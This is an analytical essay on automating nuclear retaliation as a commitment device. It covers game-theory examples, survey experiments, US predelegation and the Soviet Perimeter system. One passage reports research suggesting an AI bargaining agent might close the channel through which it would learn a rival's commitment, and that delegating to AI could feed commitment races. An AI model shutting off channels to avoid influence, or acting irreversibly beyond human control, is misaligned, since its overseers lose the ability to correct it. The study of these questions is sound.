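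Compellence is harder to automate, because the danger has to start before the other side complies. Schelling imagined a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day until the enemy gives way, with a known chance of starting a war on each spin. He noted that the more automatic the box is, the less reason the enemy has to prolong the danger by testing its owner's nerve. Suppose Meren uses such a box to get Corva off the island, with a 0.1% chance of war each day. Even if Corva agrees at once, it needs a week to evacuate, and the chance of war over that week is about 0.7%. If war is a loss of 10,000, Meren's expected loss is about 70, for an island worth 10.

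All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and small changes in them reverse the answer. The formula also leaves out Meren's other possible replies, such as arming faster, attacking the machine or building one of its own. It treats false launches as independent of the political situation, although a crisis would probably make them more likely. It also assumes that people would accept a rare catastrophe in place of a frequent small loss whenever the expected loss is lower. Kahn asked people to choose between an invulnerable force with a 1% risk of accidental war and an accident-proof one that a clever enemy could destroy. According to Wohlstetter, most chose the accident-proof force.

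Automation adds most credibility to threats over smaller stakes, where a nuclear war is hardest to justify. If V were 1,000 and Meren were still as likely to attack, Corva would lose 500 a year without a machine, as much as with the certain response in the second row of the table. But Meren would be much less likely to attack something that valuable, because it might well believe that the president would fight for it.

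### The override

The obvious way to reduce false launches is to let somebody cancel them. Suppose the machine has a false trigger in 1% of years and, without an override, always launches. With a 1% chance of attack, Corva's expected loss is 199. An override that lets the president stop 98% of the false launches also lets the president stop real ones. After a real attack, the president will want to use it for the same reason that made the original threat unbelievable. If Meren expects the president to cancel every time, the machine makes Corva's threat no more credible than it was before.

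If the override also fails 2% of the time after a real attack, r is 2%, e is 0.02% and the expected loss is 4.1, slightly lower than with no machine. Like Schelling's roulette wheel, this arrangement leaves the outcome to chance, but here the chance comes from a bad telephone line, and the arrangement works only while Meren believes that the line is bad.

Meren would also try to get the launch called off. Schelling pointed out that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides want to undo the commitment, although they may disagree about how. After bombing the port, Meren could stop firing, keep every channel to the president open and offer an explanation that lets Corva cancel without embarrassment. If Meren expects this to work, it has less to fear from attacking. Both sides would have plenty of time in the port case, because no missiles are on their way to Corva's capital. Corva could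 build in a delay of hours or days to check for errors, but a longer delay gives everyone more time to call off the launch.

Corva needs an override that works only on false alarms. It could get closer to this by making the machine wait for nuclear explosions on its soil, as Kahn's computer and later the Soviet Perimeter system did, so that a strange radar track couldn't cause a launch. But Corva could then use the machine only to threaten retaliation for a nuclear attack, and it wanted to protect a port from conventional bombs.

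Schelling did not conclude that governments should give up control. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (December 1960), he called for forces that could survive an attack and respond with care, and that didn't have to "go off like a match" at the first warning. He had found that losing control could bring a bargaining advantage, but he treated this as a reason to understand the tactic, which a rival might use whatever the United States did.

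### When both sides commit

Kahn expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own doomsday machine, and both countries to race to publish their criminal codes first. He wrote that the codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine.

Two machines can coexist if each launches only in reply to a nuclear attack, although a false launch by one would then set off the other. But suppose Corva's machine will launch unless Corva holds at least 70% of a disputed group of islands on Friday, and Meren's will launch unless Meren holds at least half. These conditions can't both be met, so if neither machine has an override, at least one will launch and start a war even though both work as designed, and neither government will be able to stop it.

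Governments could get into this position without wanting to. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind a speaker absolutely. The first person to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. But if they bargain by post, each letter binds its writer when signed but arrives days later. A house buyer might commit to paying no more than $16,000 when the seller has already mailed a binding demand for $19,000. Neither can change their price, so the sale fails even though the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer.

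Crawford (1982) and Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) turned this into formal models. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* summarises the later result: if two sides can try to commit only before they negotiate, and can't be sure of succeeding, aggressive and incompatible attempts may be unavoidable. To see why, suppose two firms are dividing 10, and each can try to bind itself to accept nothing less than the full 10. An attempt works half the time. If one firm succeeds, it gets 10. If neither does, they split the money equally, and if both do, they get nothing. When its rival tries, a firm averages 3.75 by trying and 2.5 by holding back. When its rival holds back, it averages 7.5 by trying and gets 5 by holding back. So both firms try, and each averages 3.75 instead of the 5 it would get if both held back, with the deal collapsing one time in four.

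This reasoning doesn't transfer directly to nuclear war. If a collision means losing 10,000 instead of nothing, the game is Chicken again, with 5 to gain by committing first. Corva should commit only if it thinks the chance that Meren has already committed is below about 1 in 2,000. Schelling thought that awareness of this danger would discourage commitments, and among careful governments it probably would. A collision happens when a government is wrongly sure that it is committing first. If Corva's intelligence service estimates the chance that Meren has already committed at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100, Corva will commit even though the real risk is too high.

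Each side also has a reason to avoid learning of the other's commitment. In Schelling's postal example, the bargainer who can't receive messages has the advantage, because news of the other's commitment can't deter him. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) finds that an AI agent might similarly be tempted to close the channel through which it would learn of a rival's commitment, to show that the rival can't influence it. The rival might do the same. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that if a commitment is credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, each side has more reason to delegate to AI, which could feed a "commitment race".

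Conditional commitments might prevent some collisions. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can commit to a program whose demands depend on the other agent's program, so Corva's machine could hold out for 70% only if Meren's was willing to accept 30%. But the model assumes all commitments are fully credible and neither side has private information, and Corva and Meren are in a crisis largely because neither assumption holds.

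An override would weaken Corva's threat, but it would also give Corva a way out if Meren has made a threat too. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) note in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that when backing down is a choice with a known penalty, theory typically predicts an efficient agreement, and commitments affect only who gets more.

Their own experiment is more encouraging than the theory. Pairs of people divided 12 euros, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 and the responder nothing. When only the responder could make an irrevocable commitment, a selfish responder should have demanded 10, but most asked for about half. When both could commit, responders kept even closer to an equal split. In the late rounds, almost no money was wasted in either version. But half of 12 euros is an obvious compromise, while Corva and Meren would first have to agree on what counts as half, just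 after one of them has seized the island.

### Systems that weigh consequences

Kahn's computer only had to count explosions. Corva might instead give launch authority to an AI agent that compares the likely outcomes before it acts. After an attack on the port, that agent would face the same choice as the president, and if it picked the better outcome for Corva, it wouldn't launch either. Meren can work this out in advance. Schwartz and Horowitz's argument makes an exception for machines whose programming takes costs into account, which clearly covers a capable agent working in Corva's interest.

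A language model that can reason about commitment may still not act firmly. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models through simulated nuclear crises. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Yet GPT-5.2 "earned credibility for its *passivity*", the opposite of what Corva would want. The results show that putting software in charge doesn't guarantee firmness, but these were games and the models differed, so they don't show what a launch system would do.

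An AI that only gives information can also weaken a threat. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games a well-informed AI leaves a defender worse off because the AI can't commit to staying silent. Something similar could happen to Corva. Suppose there is a 2% chance that its president would mistake a raid on the port for the start of a nuclear attack and launch, and that this is enough to deter Meren. Corva then installs an AI that reliably recognises a limited raid and tells the president. The chance of a mistaken launch falls to almost nothing, and the raid becomes safe for Meren. Corva could restore the old threat by committing the AI to silence in advance, but few presidents would want to know less about an attack. Losing this deterrent may also be worthwhile, since the same AI makes an accidental war less likely.

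Corva could train its agent to launch whatever the consequences. The agent would then work almost like a fixed rule, but it would be harder to inspect, and anyone able to retrain it could override it. A more practical design would use a classifier to recognise the attack and a fixed rule to order the launch. The confidence that the rule requires from the classifier would then affect both r and e. If it requires 99.9%, false launches become rarer, but so do launches after real attacks that look unusual, and Meren can try to make its attack look unusual. If it requires only 90%, both kinds of launch become more common.

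## Would an adversary believe an automated threat?

Suppose Corva announces that a computer will launch a nuclear missile at Meren if Meren bombs one of its ports. Meren can photograph the computer's bunker by satellite, but it can't see whether the software would really launch the missile, whether Corva's president has a secret way to cancel the launch, or whether a programmer will change the software tonight. Meren therefore can't verify the threat the way a driver in a game of chicken can see that the other driver has thrown away the steering wheel.

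### Secret instructions

Economists have studied a similar problem in people who hire agents to bargain for them. A firm that pays its negotiator only for turning down bad offers may get better ones if the other side knows about the contract. Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that a secret contract couldn't change the equilibrium outcome if everyone knew that some contract would solve the usual problems of controlling an agent, and if employer and agent had the same preferences over income and effort. The other side can't respond to instructions it can't see, so the employer gains nothing by giving instructions that would hurt him if the agent followed them.

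Corva is in this position. In the earlier example, the port was worth 10 to Corva, and its expected loss without a machine was 5 a year. A machine that launched after 2% of attacks, and never by mistake, cut that loss to 2.1. A dummy that frightened Meren just as much would cut it to 0.1, because Corva would lose only the port in the 1% of years when Meren attacked. Whatever Meren believes, Corva does better with the dummy. Meren can work this out, so it should assume the machine is a dummy and bomb the port.

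Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found that Katz's result can be avoided in cases where the other side can at least see that somebody has hired an agent. In their example, one player offers another either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. A second player without an agent would accept $1, so the first player offers that. But the second player can hire an agent, either a tough one who refuses the low offer or a soft one who accepts anything. Paying for a soft agent seems pointless, since the player could accept the $1 without help. On seeing an agent, the first player should therefore infer that it is tough and offer $5.

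A launch computer that never launches is worth building if Meren believes it's real, so Meren can't rule out a dummy by asking why Corva would build one. In the dollar example, the employer has no reason to cheat because the tough agent costs the same as the soft one, but a real launch computer exposes Corva to a nuclear war and a dummy doesn't. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that nobody renegotiates the agent's contract once the game has begun, whereas Corva could rewrite its software at any time.

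Katz allowed for an exception that may matter more for real governments. When his conditions fail, as he thought they typically would, contract terms that an employer adopts for some other reason can still commit the agent as a side effect. A dictator who fears a coup might automate launches so that his generals can't control them, whatever Meren thinks. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that claims of automation may be more believable from autocracies known to distrust their armed forces, and from governments that are losing a war and ready to gamble. But a government that automates because it fears for its own survival would probably build a machine to retaliate for an attack on the capital. Such a machine might not stop Meren from bombing the port, even if Meren fully believed in it.

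It is also unclear whether people draw the inference Koçkesen and Ok describe. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports an experiment in which unobserved delegation lowered the responder's share, because proposers expected the agent to accept worse offers. People may expect a computer to be tougher than a hired human, but that expectation would come from their beliefs about computers, not from the logic of delegation.

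### Almost perfect intelligence

Meren can use spies as well as logic. Suppose they report correctly 99% of the time whether the machine is real and switched on. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the advantage of moving first.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) uses a small game that shows why. A leader moves, then a follower gets a report of the move and responds. The players saw their options only as letters, but the options were equivalent to those below. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

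| | Follower gives way | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader commits | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the report is always right, the leader should commit, because the follower will then give way and the leader will get 4.80 instead of 3.20. If 1% of reports are wrong, a follower who is sure the leader will commit will treat a report that the leader held back as an error and give way anyway. The leader can then get 6.40 by holding back, so the follower is wrong to be sure. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the one where the leader holds back and the follower resists.

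Corva's incentives have the same structure. Whatever Meren does, Corva would rather have the machine off, and it benefits from switching the machine on only if Meren notices and changes its behaviour. If Meren were so sure the machine was on that it dismissed contrary reports, Corva could secretly turn the machine off.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomised choices. With 1% noise, Huck and Müller's game has another equilibrium in which the leader commits 99% of the time. The follower always gives way after a report of commitment, and gives way about half the time after a report that the leader held back. The leader earns about 4.78 on average, almost as much as with perfect reports. Van Damme and Hurkens also offered a theory of how players choose between equilibria, which selects this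 one.

In Huck and Müller's experiment with students in Berlin, most leaders ended up committing. The players drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether each report would be false. When each report had a 1% chance of being false, 13 of 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. When the chance was 10%, the figures were 7 and 14. Followers mostly took the reports at face value, and leaders learned that committing was worthwhile.

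This should encourage Corva only a little. The students knew the error rate, and after every round they opened an envelope that showed what the leader had really done. Meren gets one round and doesn't know how often its spies are wrong. Their errors also aren't random, because Corva is trying to cause them.

Spying also costs money. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a little to observe the leader's move, the payoffs are the same as if it couldn't see the move at all. If Meren were certain of what its spies would find, it wouldn't pay them to look, and Corva could then switch off the machine. In that paper, commitment regains its value when players aren't fully rational, which may be why the students did so well with it.

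Corva's best hope is that Meren doesn't need much convincing. In the earlier example, a 0.1% risk of a launch was enough to deter Meren. If the machine would launch after 2% of attacks, Meren should stay away once it thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that the machine is real. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly argue that a claim of automation can work without being fully believed. But if Meren gave way at a 0.1% risk, any nuclear state could make it give way by claiming, even falsely, to have such a machine, so Meren has a good reason to become known for ignoring these claims.

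### Backing up the claim

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) suggests testing the system, making public statements and sending private messages to the target to make it more believable that a threat is automated. Each helps, but a bluffer can imitate most of them.

Corva could test the computer by feeding it simulated data of an attack and letting foreign journalists watch it launch an unarmed missile into the ocean. This would show that the computer can launch, but not that it will be on next week or that the president can't stop it. Publishing the source code would reveal more, but Schwartz and Horowitz think states are highly unlikely to do this because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Meren also couldn't tell whether the published code was the code Corva was running.

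A public statement puts the president's reputation at risk, because an attack on the port could expose the bluff. In the numerical example, the real machine leaves Corva 2 a year worse off than the dummy would, and there is a 1% chance of an attack. The president's loss from exposure would therefore have to be about 200, or twenty times the value of the port, before honesty became the better policy. Even then, an attack might not expose the bluff. If Corva has said that its machine launches only 2% of the time, everyone should expect nothing to happen after an attack, even if the machine is real.

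If Corva sends its messages privately, Meren can give way without public embarrassment, and Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that private messages can add credibility. Meren may put more trust in evidence that Corva doesn't seem to want it to have, such as an intercepted order to missile crews or an engineer's complaint about the missing override. Such evidence could help Meren tell true claims from false ones, but Corva's security services could stage both the order and the complaint.

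Schwartz and Horowitz point out that if automation makes threats more effective, states have an incentive to claim they have automated without taking the risk of doing so. In *Lying about Delegation*, Sutan and Vranceanu observed similar false claims among students dividing money. A proposer could let a third person decide how to split 200 units, or make the decision alone and falsely blame the third person. A successful liar kept 160, compared with 120 for a proposer who openly made the decision. A substantial number of proposers lied, though many didn't, and responders accepted poor offers more readily when such lies were possible. The liars wanted to escape blame rather than frighten anybody, but as with Corva, nobody could check their claims.

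Schwartz and Horowitz expect bluffers who get caught to lose credibility over time and truthful governments to gain it. I doubt that truthful governments would gain credibility if their machines worked, because a machine that deters every attack is never triggered, so adversaries never see that it was real.

### Medvedev and the "Dead Hand"

A government can also hint at automation without claiming it. On 31 July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, told Donald Trump to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand", another name for the Soviet Perimeter system, could be. Meduza's *Trump orders two nuclear submarines to appropriate regions* (2025) reports that Trump had given the Kremlin until 8 August to end its invasion of Ukraine or face tougher sanctions. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines* (2025) reports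 that Medvedev called the ultimatum a "step towards war".

When Medvedev threatened Trump with the Dead Hand, he half denied that it existed. DW (2025) translated his description of the system as "fabled", while The Blaze's *Unintended consequences* (2025) gave it as "non-existent in nature". According to The Blaze, however, the commander of Russia's missile forces had told a newspaper in 2011 that the system was "on combat duty".

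The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions". Axios's *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia* (2025) quotes his explanation, "just in case these foolish and inflammatory statements are more than just that". The Moscow Times' *Trump Deploys Nuclear Submarines in Row With Russia* (2025) noted that he didn't say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered, where they would go, or which remark had prompted the order. The United States keeps armed submarines on permanent patrol in secret locations, so the public couldn't tell whether any submarine had moved, just as outsiders couldn't inspect the machine the other side had hinted at.

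Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, found it unclear what the order entailed but considered the order a surprisingly strong signal and useful for deterring Russian nuclear coercion. The Kremlin played down the order on 4 August and called for restraint in nuclear rhetoric (Shelton, 2025, *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*).

The exchange shows that a senior official may use talk of automated retaliation to intimidate, and that a president may answer mere talk with a military announcement. It is very weak evidence of whether automated threats work. Medvedev named no act that would trigger a launch and didn't say that anyone had switched the system on. A system for retaliating after a nuclear attack also had no obvious connection to sanctions. Trump may not have been reacting to the Dead Hand at all, since Medvedev had also hinted at nuclear weapons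 transfers to Iran.

### The Estonia experiments

There is no historical record of automated nuclear coercion, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

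In one version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to his military. In the other, Russian AI systems would make the final decision and launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The agencies confirm that the order has been given and that the system is on.

Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake even if NATO held back. They also said whether they would support crossing the line. The table compares the results for the automated threat with those for the ordinary one.

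| | Study 1: 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Study 2: about 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Study 3: 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significant | About 9 points lower |
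| Chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

In Study 1, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the non-automated version. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to make people see Russia as more dangerous, want more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more. It had no significant effect on any of these, possibly because an ordinary nuclear threat had already changed opinion about as much as any threat could.

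For Study 2, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might have an override. The effect on belief remained, but the effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer significant. They also used this milder wording for the MPs. Each MP read both versions in random order, which gets more data from a small sample but makes it easier for participants to guess what the researchers are comparing. They cite earlier research finding that such guessing rarely changes the results much.

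The nine points amount to roughly ten MPs, and the p-value of about 0.02 is borderline once one allows for the study's three outcomes. Making the threat explicit changed the MPs' beliefs more than automating it did. After reading an earlier, vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3%. The explicit threat raised that figure by about four points, and automating it added about half a point.

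A larger problem is that respondents didn't have to decide whether to believe Putin, because the intelligence agencies had already told them that the machine was on. Meren would have the most trouble establishing that fact. The experiments therefore measure how people react to a machine they have been told is real. If only a fifth of the public in Study 1 had believed in it, and everyone else had reacted as they would to Putin's ordinary threat, the 12.3 points would have shrunk to about 2.5. People who suspected a bluff might even have taken Putin less seriously than if he had never mentioned a computer.

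Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty could weaken the effect and leave its precise role to future research. In their later article, they still write that the results suggest a reasonable non-zero probability of automation might be enough to make states consider backing down. That may be true, and the low thresholds in the port example are consistent with it. But the surveys didn't test this, because they never varied how sure respondents were that the machine existed.

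The accident figures raise another difficulty. Respondents in Study 1 thought the computer about 12 points more likely than Putin to launch if NATO crossed the line, and about 13 points more likely to launch if it didn't. By their estimates, crossing the line therefore added about as much risk with the computer in charge as with Putin. Among the MPs, the added risk was about 12 points with Putin and 11 with the computer. Someone who compared the risks of crossing and not crossing would have had no more reason to back down from the computer than from Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could still persuade the target to give way. That could happen if giving way would get the machine switched off, but Putin's threat in the scenario didn't offer that.

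### Why back down from a threat that seems no more likely?

The MPs believed the two threats about equally but were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate of the automated threat's credibility, since the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer, and so preferred the safer course. Or they may have thought they could more easily justify backing down to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine.

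Uncertainty alone isn't enough for the first explanation, because an MP who cared only about the average outcome would treat a confident 39% and a vague guess centred on 39% in the same way. The MPs would also have to dislike not knowing the odds, separately from disliking the odds themselves. Many people do, so this explanation is plausible. So is the one about voters, but the survey tested neither. A third possibility is that the MPs expected the computer to do more damage. The question was about the chance of *at least one* nuclear weapon, so an MP could give the same answer for both threats while fearing that Putin would stop after one and the computer wouldn't.

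Respondents were also much harder to deter than the players in the theory. In the game of Chicken described earlier, a 1% chance of a crash was enough to make a driver swerve. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 39%, and a majority of the public thought that Putin would carry out an explicit threat, yet 42–47% of the public in Study 1 supported crossing the line. Perhaps they cared strongly about Estonia, or perhaps people wouldn't act on the beliefs they report in a survey. Either way, the nine points are not a sound basis for forecasting what a British cabinet would do.

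While the Estonia studies look at the audience that receives a threat, an American experiment by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, looks at the public of the leader who makes one. It tested the "commitment trap", Scott Sagan's argument that even a vague nuclear threat can push a president into using nuclear weapons to protect his reputation. The researchers gave 1,001 Americans a scenario in which a fictional president either made no threat, warned North Korea of an "overwhelming and devastating" response to a chemical attack, or explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and the president responded with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

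A president who made a threat and then used conventional weapons lost significant approval only if the threat had been explicit. But neither threat increased respondents' support for nuclear use, and after the vague threat they approved less of a president who used nuclear weapons than of one who didn't. The explicit threat therefore gave the president a small political incentive to carry it out, but didn't persuade the public that he should.

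The two sets of experiments had different results on how much explicit wording adds to belief in a threat. In a follow-up, the Americans thought nuclear use only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the vague one, and the difference wasn't significant. In Britain, the share of the public who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat. Much of the gap may be because the Americans were judging their own president while the British were judging Putin.

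The American result means that a public announcement adds less credibility to Corva's automated threat than it first appears to. If Meren bombs the port and the computer does nothing, Corva's voters will learn that their president lied about the computer. They may well forgive the lie, because they will also learn that they aren't about to die in a nuclear war.

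## Has any nuclear state automated its decision to retaliate?

There is little evidence that any country has ever left the whole decision to retaliate to a computer. The United States and the Soviet Union both prepared to retaliate even if an attack had already killed their leaders. American presidents gave a few senior commanders advance authority to launch. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which automated much of the process, using sensors to detect an attack and rockets to transmit launch orders by radio. In most accounts, officers in a bunker still decided whether to launch.

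### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons to always work when it orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without authority. Many measures that help with one of these goals make the other harder to achieve, which Feaver and Geers call the always-never dilemma in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. For example, requiring a code that only the president holds prevents a rogue colonel from firing a missile, but it also prevents a loyal colonel from firing it after the president has died.

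Predelegation favours "always". A general who may have to launch after losing every link to Washington must hold everything a valid order needs, so an unauthorised order from him would also look valid to the crews who received it. Launch on warning also favours "always", since an attack can't destroy missiles that have already left their silos. But *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) notes that it forces a government to design its procedures for speed and to rely on whatever its warning system reports. Automation goes furthest, because a machine can launch when everyone with authority is dead, out of contact or unwilling. It could therefore launch even if they had refused because the attack wasn't real.

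### Commanders with advance authority

General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command and its nuclear bombers, argued in 1950 that senior officers had to be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. President Eisenhower gradually accepted this, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In late 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved wider guidelines in May 1957 and instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands in late 1959. Feaver and Geers write that up to seven commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

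A commander's permitted response depended on what the Soviet Union had done. The table is based on documents the National Security Archive later released, which cover the rules under Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers approach the United States, or submarines are about to fire at it | Attack them with nuclear weapons in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, without consulting the president |
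| Soviet strategic forces attack the continental United States | Try to reach the president. If that fails, the head of Strategic Air Command orders an attack on Soviet territory |
| Soviet forces attack American forces abroad | Try to reach the president. If that fails, or to avert a catastrophic defeat, use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory unless the United States is also under attack |

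The instructions also included safeguards against mistaken or unauthorized retaliation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* told the general to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". Before he could retaliate, approved procedures had to confirm that a nuclear attack had occurred, and his authority lapsed once he could reach the president or a successor. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required that commander to warn bomber crews that he might recall them on the way, which he could not do with a missile.

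Some officials still thought Eisenhower's instructions too dangerous. In January 1961 White House adviser McGeorge Bundy warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a subordinate facing "a substantial Russian military action" might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in place, so they applied during the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander could mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Yet according to the National Security Archive, McNamara recommended an updated version in March 1964 that was "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

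The plans also came to allow a larger response. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, describes a February 1957 draft that limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets. By October 1968, a plan called Furtherance provided, in some circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Johnson's advisers then proposed allowing a response against only one of them, and answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. According to Feaver and Geers, the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the 1950s provisions in 1976, and the public doesn't know whether any predelegation remains.

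All of this was secret, which is odd if the aim was deterrence, because Moscow couldn't fear orders it didn't know about. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election, raised the subject, Johnson denied that any such authority existed, and he didn't correct the record when Bundy advised him to make a statement. Feaver and Geers point out that an enemy who learns too much about the arrangements may work out how to defeat them. Allies were another difficulty, since weapons fired at Soviet bombers would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada.

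The secrecy also suggests that presidents saw predelegation as insurance rather than as a threat. Soviet leaders already had reason to fear American retaliation, and the instructions made it harder for them to avoid it by killing the president. Soviet planners may have suspected that such instructions existed, but no president used them to make a threat more believable.

### Perimeter, step by step

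In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that "our rockets will fire automatically". His country first tested Perimeter 25 years later. By then its leaders feared decapitation, a strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand*, a history of the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear took hold in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe.

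Perimeter stayed semi-dormant unless a senior official switched it on in a crisis, according to a 2009 *Wired* article by Nicholas Thompson, excerpted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). Blair, a former American missile launch officer who had interviewed Russians involved in designing and running the system, describes the procedure in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). The Soviet General Staff would send a special radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and the station could then operate on its own.

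Once switched on, the system monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the General Staff's war room. In Thompson's account, quoted in HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, if the link was intact and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed quietly, the system would shut down, since officials who could order retaliation were presumably still alive. If the link was broken, launch authority passed straight to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

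The crew could then launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters. Blair writes that in about 30 minutes these would cross the missile fields of Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine and signal the nuclear missiles to fire, with no action by the local crews.

He also describes a test on 13 November 1984. The General Staff activated the radio station from a mock war room in Leningrad, and the station sent a launch order to a command rocket at a test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a missile there, which launched toward a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both missiles, 40 minutes apart, but the exercise looked unremarkable. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), which credits Colonel Valery Yarynich with getting it to work.

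### How much did the crew decide?

The accounts differ most on what happened in the bunker. In Blair's version, a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was automatic. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists found his account unlikely but not impossible. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, describes three officers launching the command rockets. Hoffman, as quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, writes that the officers "could" launch if they had permission in advance, seismic evidence of nuclear strikes and no communications. RAND calls the system automated because it allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, but that would also be true of a bunker crew acting on its own judgement.

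The most direct testimony comes from Viktor Surikov, who had worked on Soviet missile systems for over 30 years. In September 1993, a month before Blair's article, he told an American interviewer that he and his staff had designed a fully automatic trigger. It would have used seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reports that the head of his institute and the party secretary for military industry approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, apparently while chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized".

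This account comes from Surikov's memory, as recorded in an interviewer's notes, and Korobushin had told the same interviewer months earlier that the system existed. But Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own design. The rejection might also explain some of the confusion, because people who had worked on the automatic version could have described it to Blair as if it were in service.

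The crew's freedom may also have depended more on its orders than on the equipment. The officers could have used the same consoles whether they were ordered to fire as soon as the conditions were met or to use their judgement, and it is unclear from these accounts which orders they had. Either way, they could have checked very little, because with the line to Moscow dead they would have relied mainly on the sensors for information. Perimeter probably had a human in the loop, but that person would have found it hard to tell a real attack from the kind of accidental explosion that worried McNamara.

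Russia seems to have kept the system. Blair wrote in 1993 that it was constantly on combat alert, while ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* described it in 2009 as in place but on lower alert. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has since called it improved and functioning, though Warrior Maven found both words unclear. He did not say that newer software had replaced the bunker crew.

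### A reason to wait

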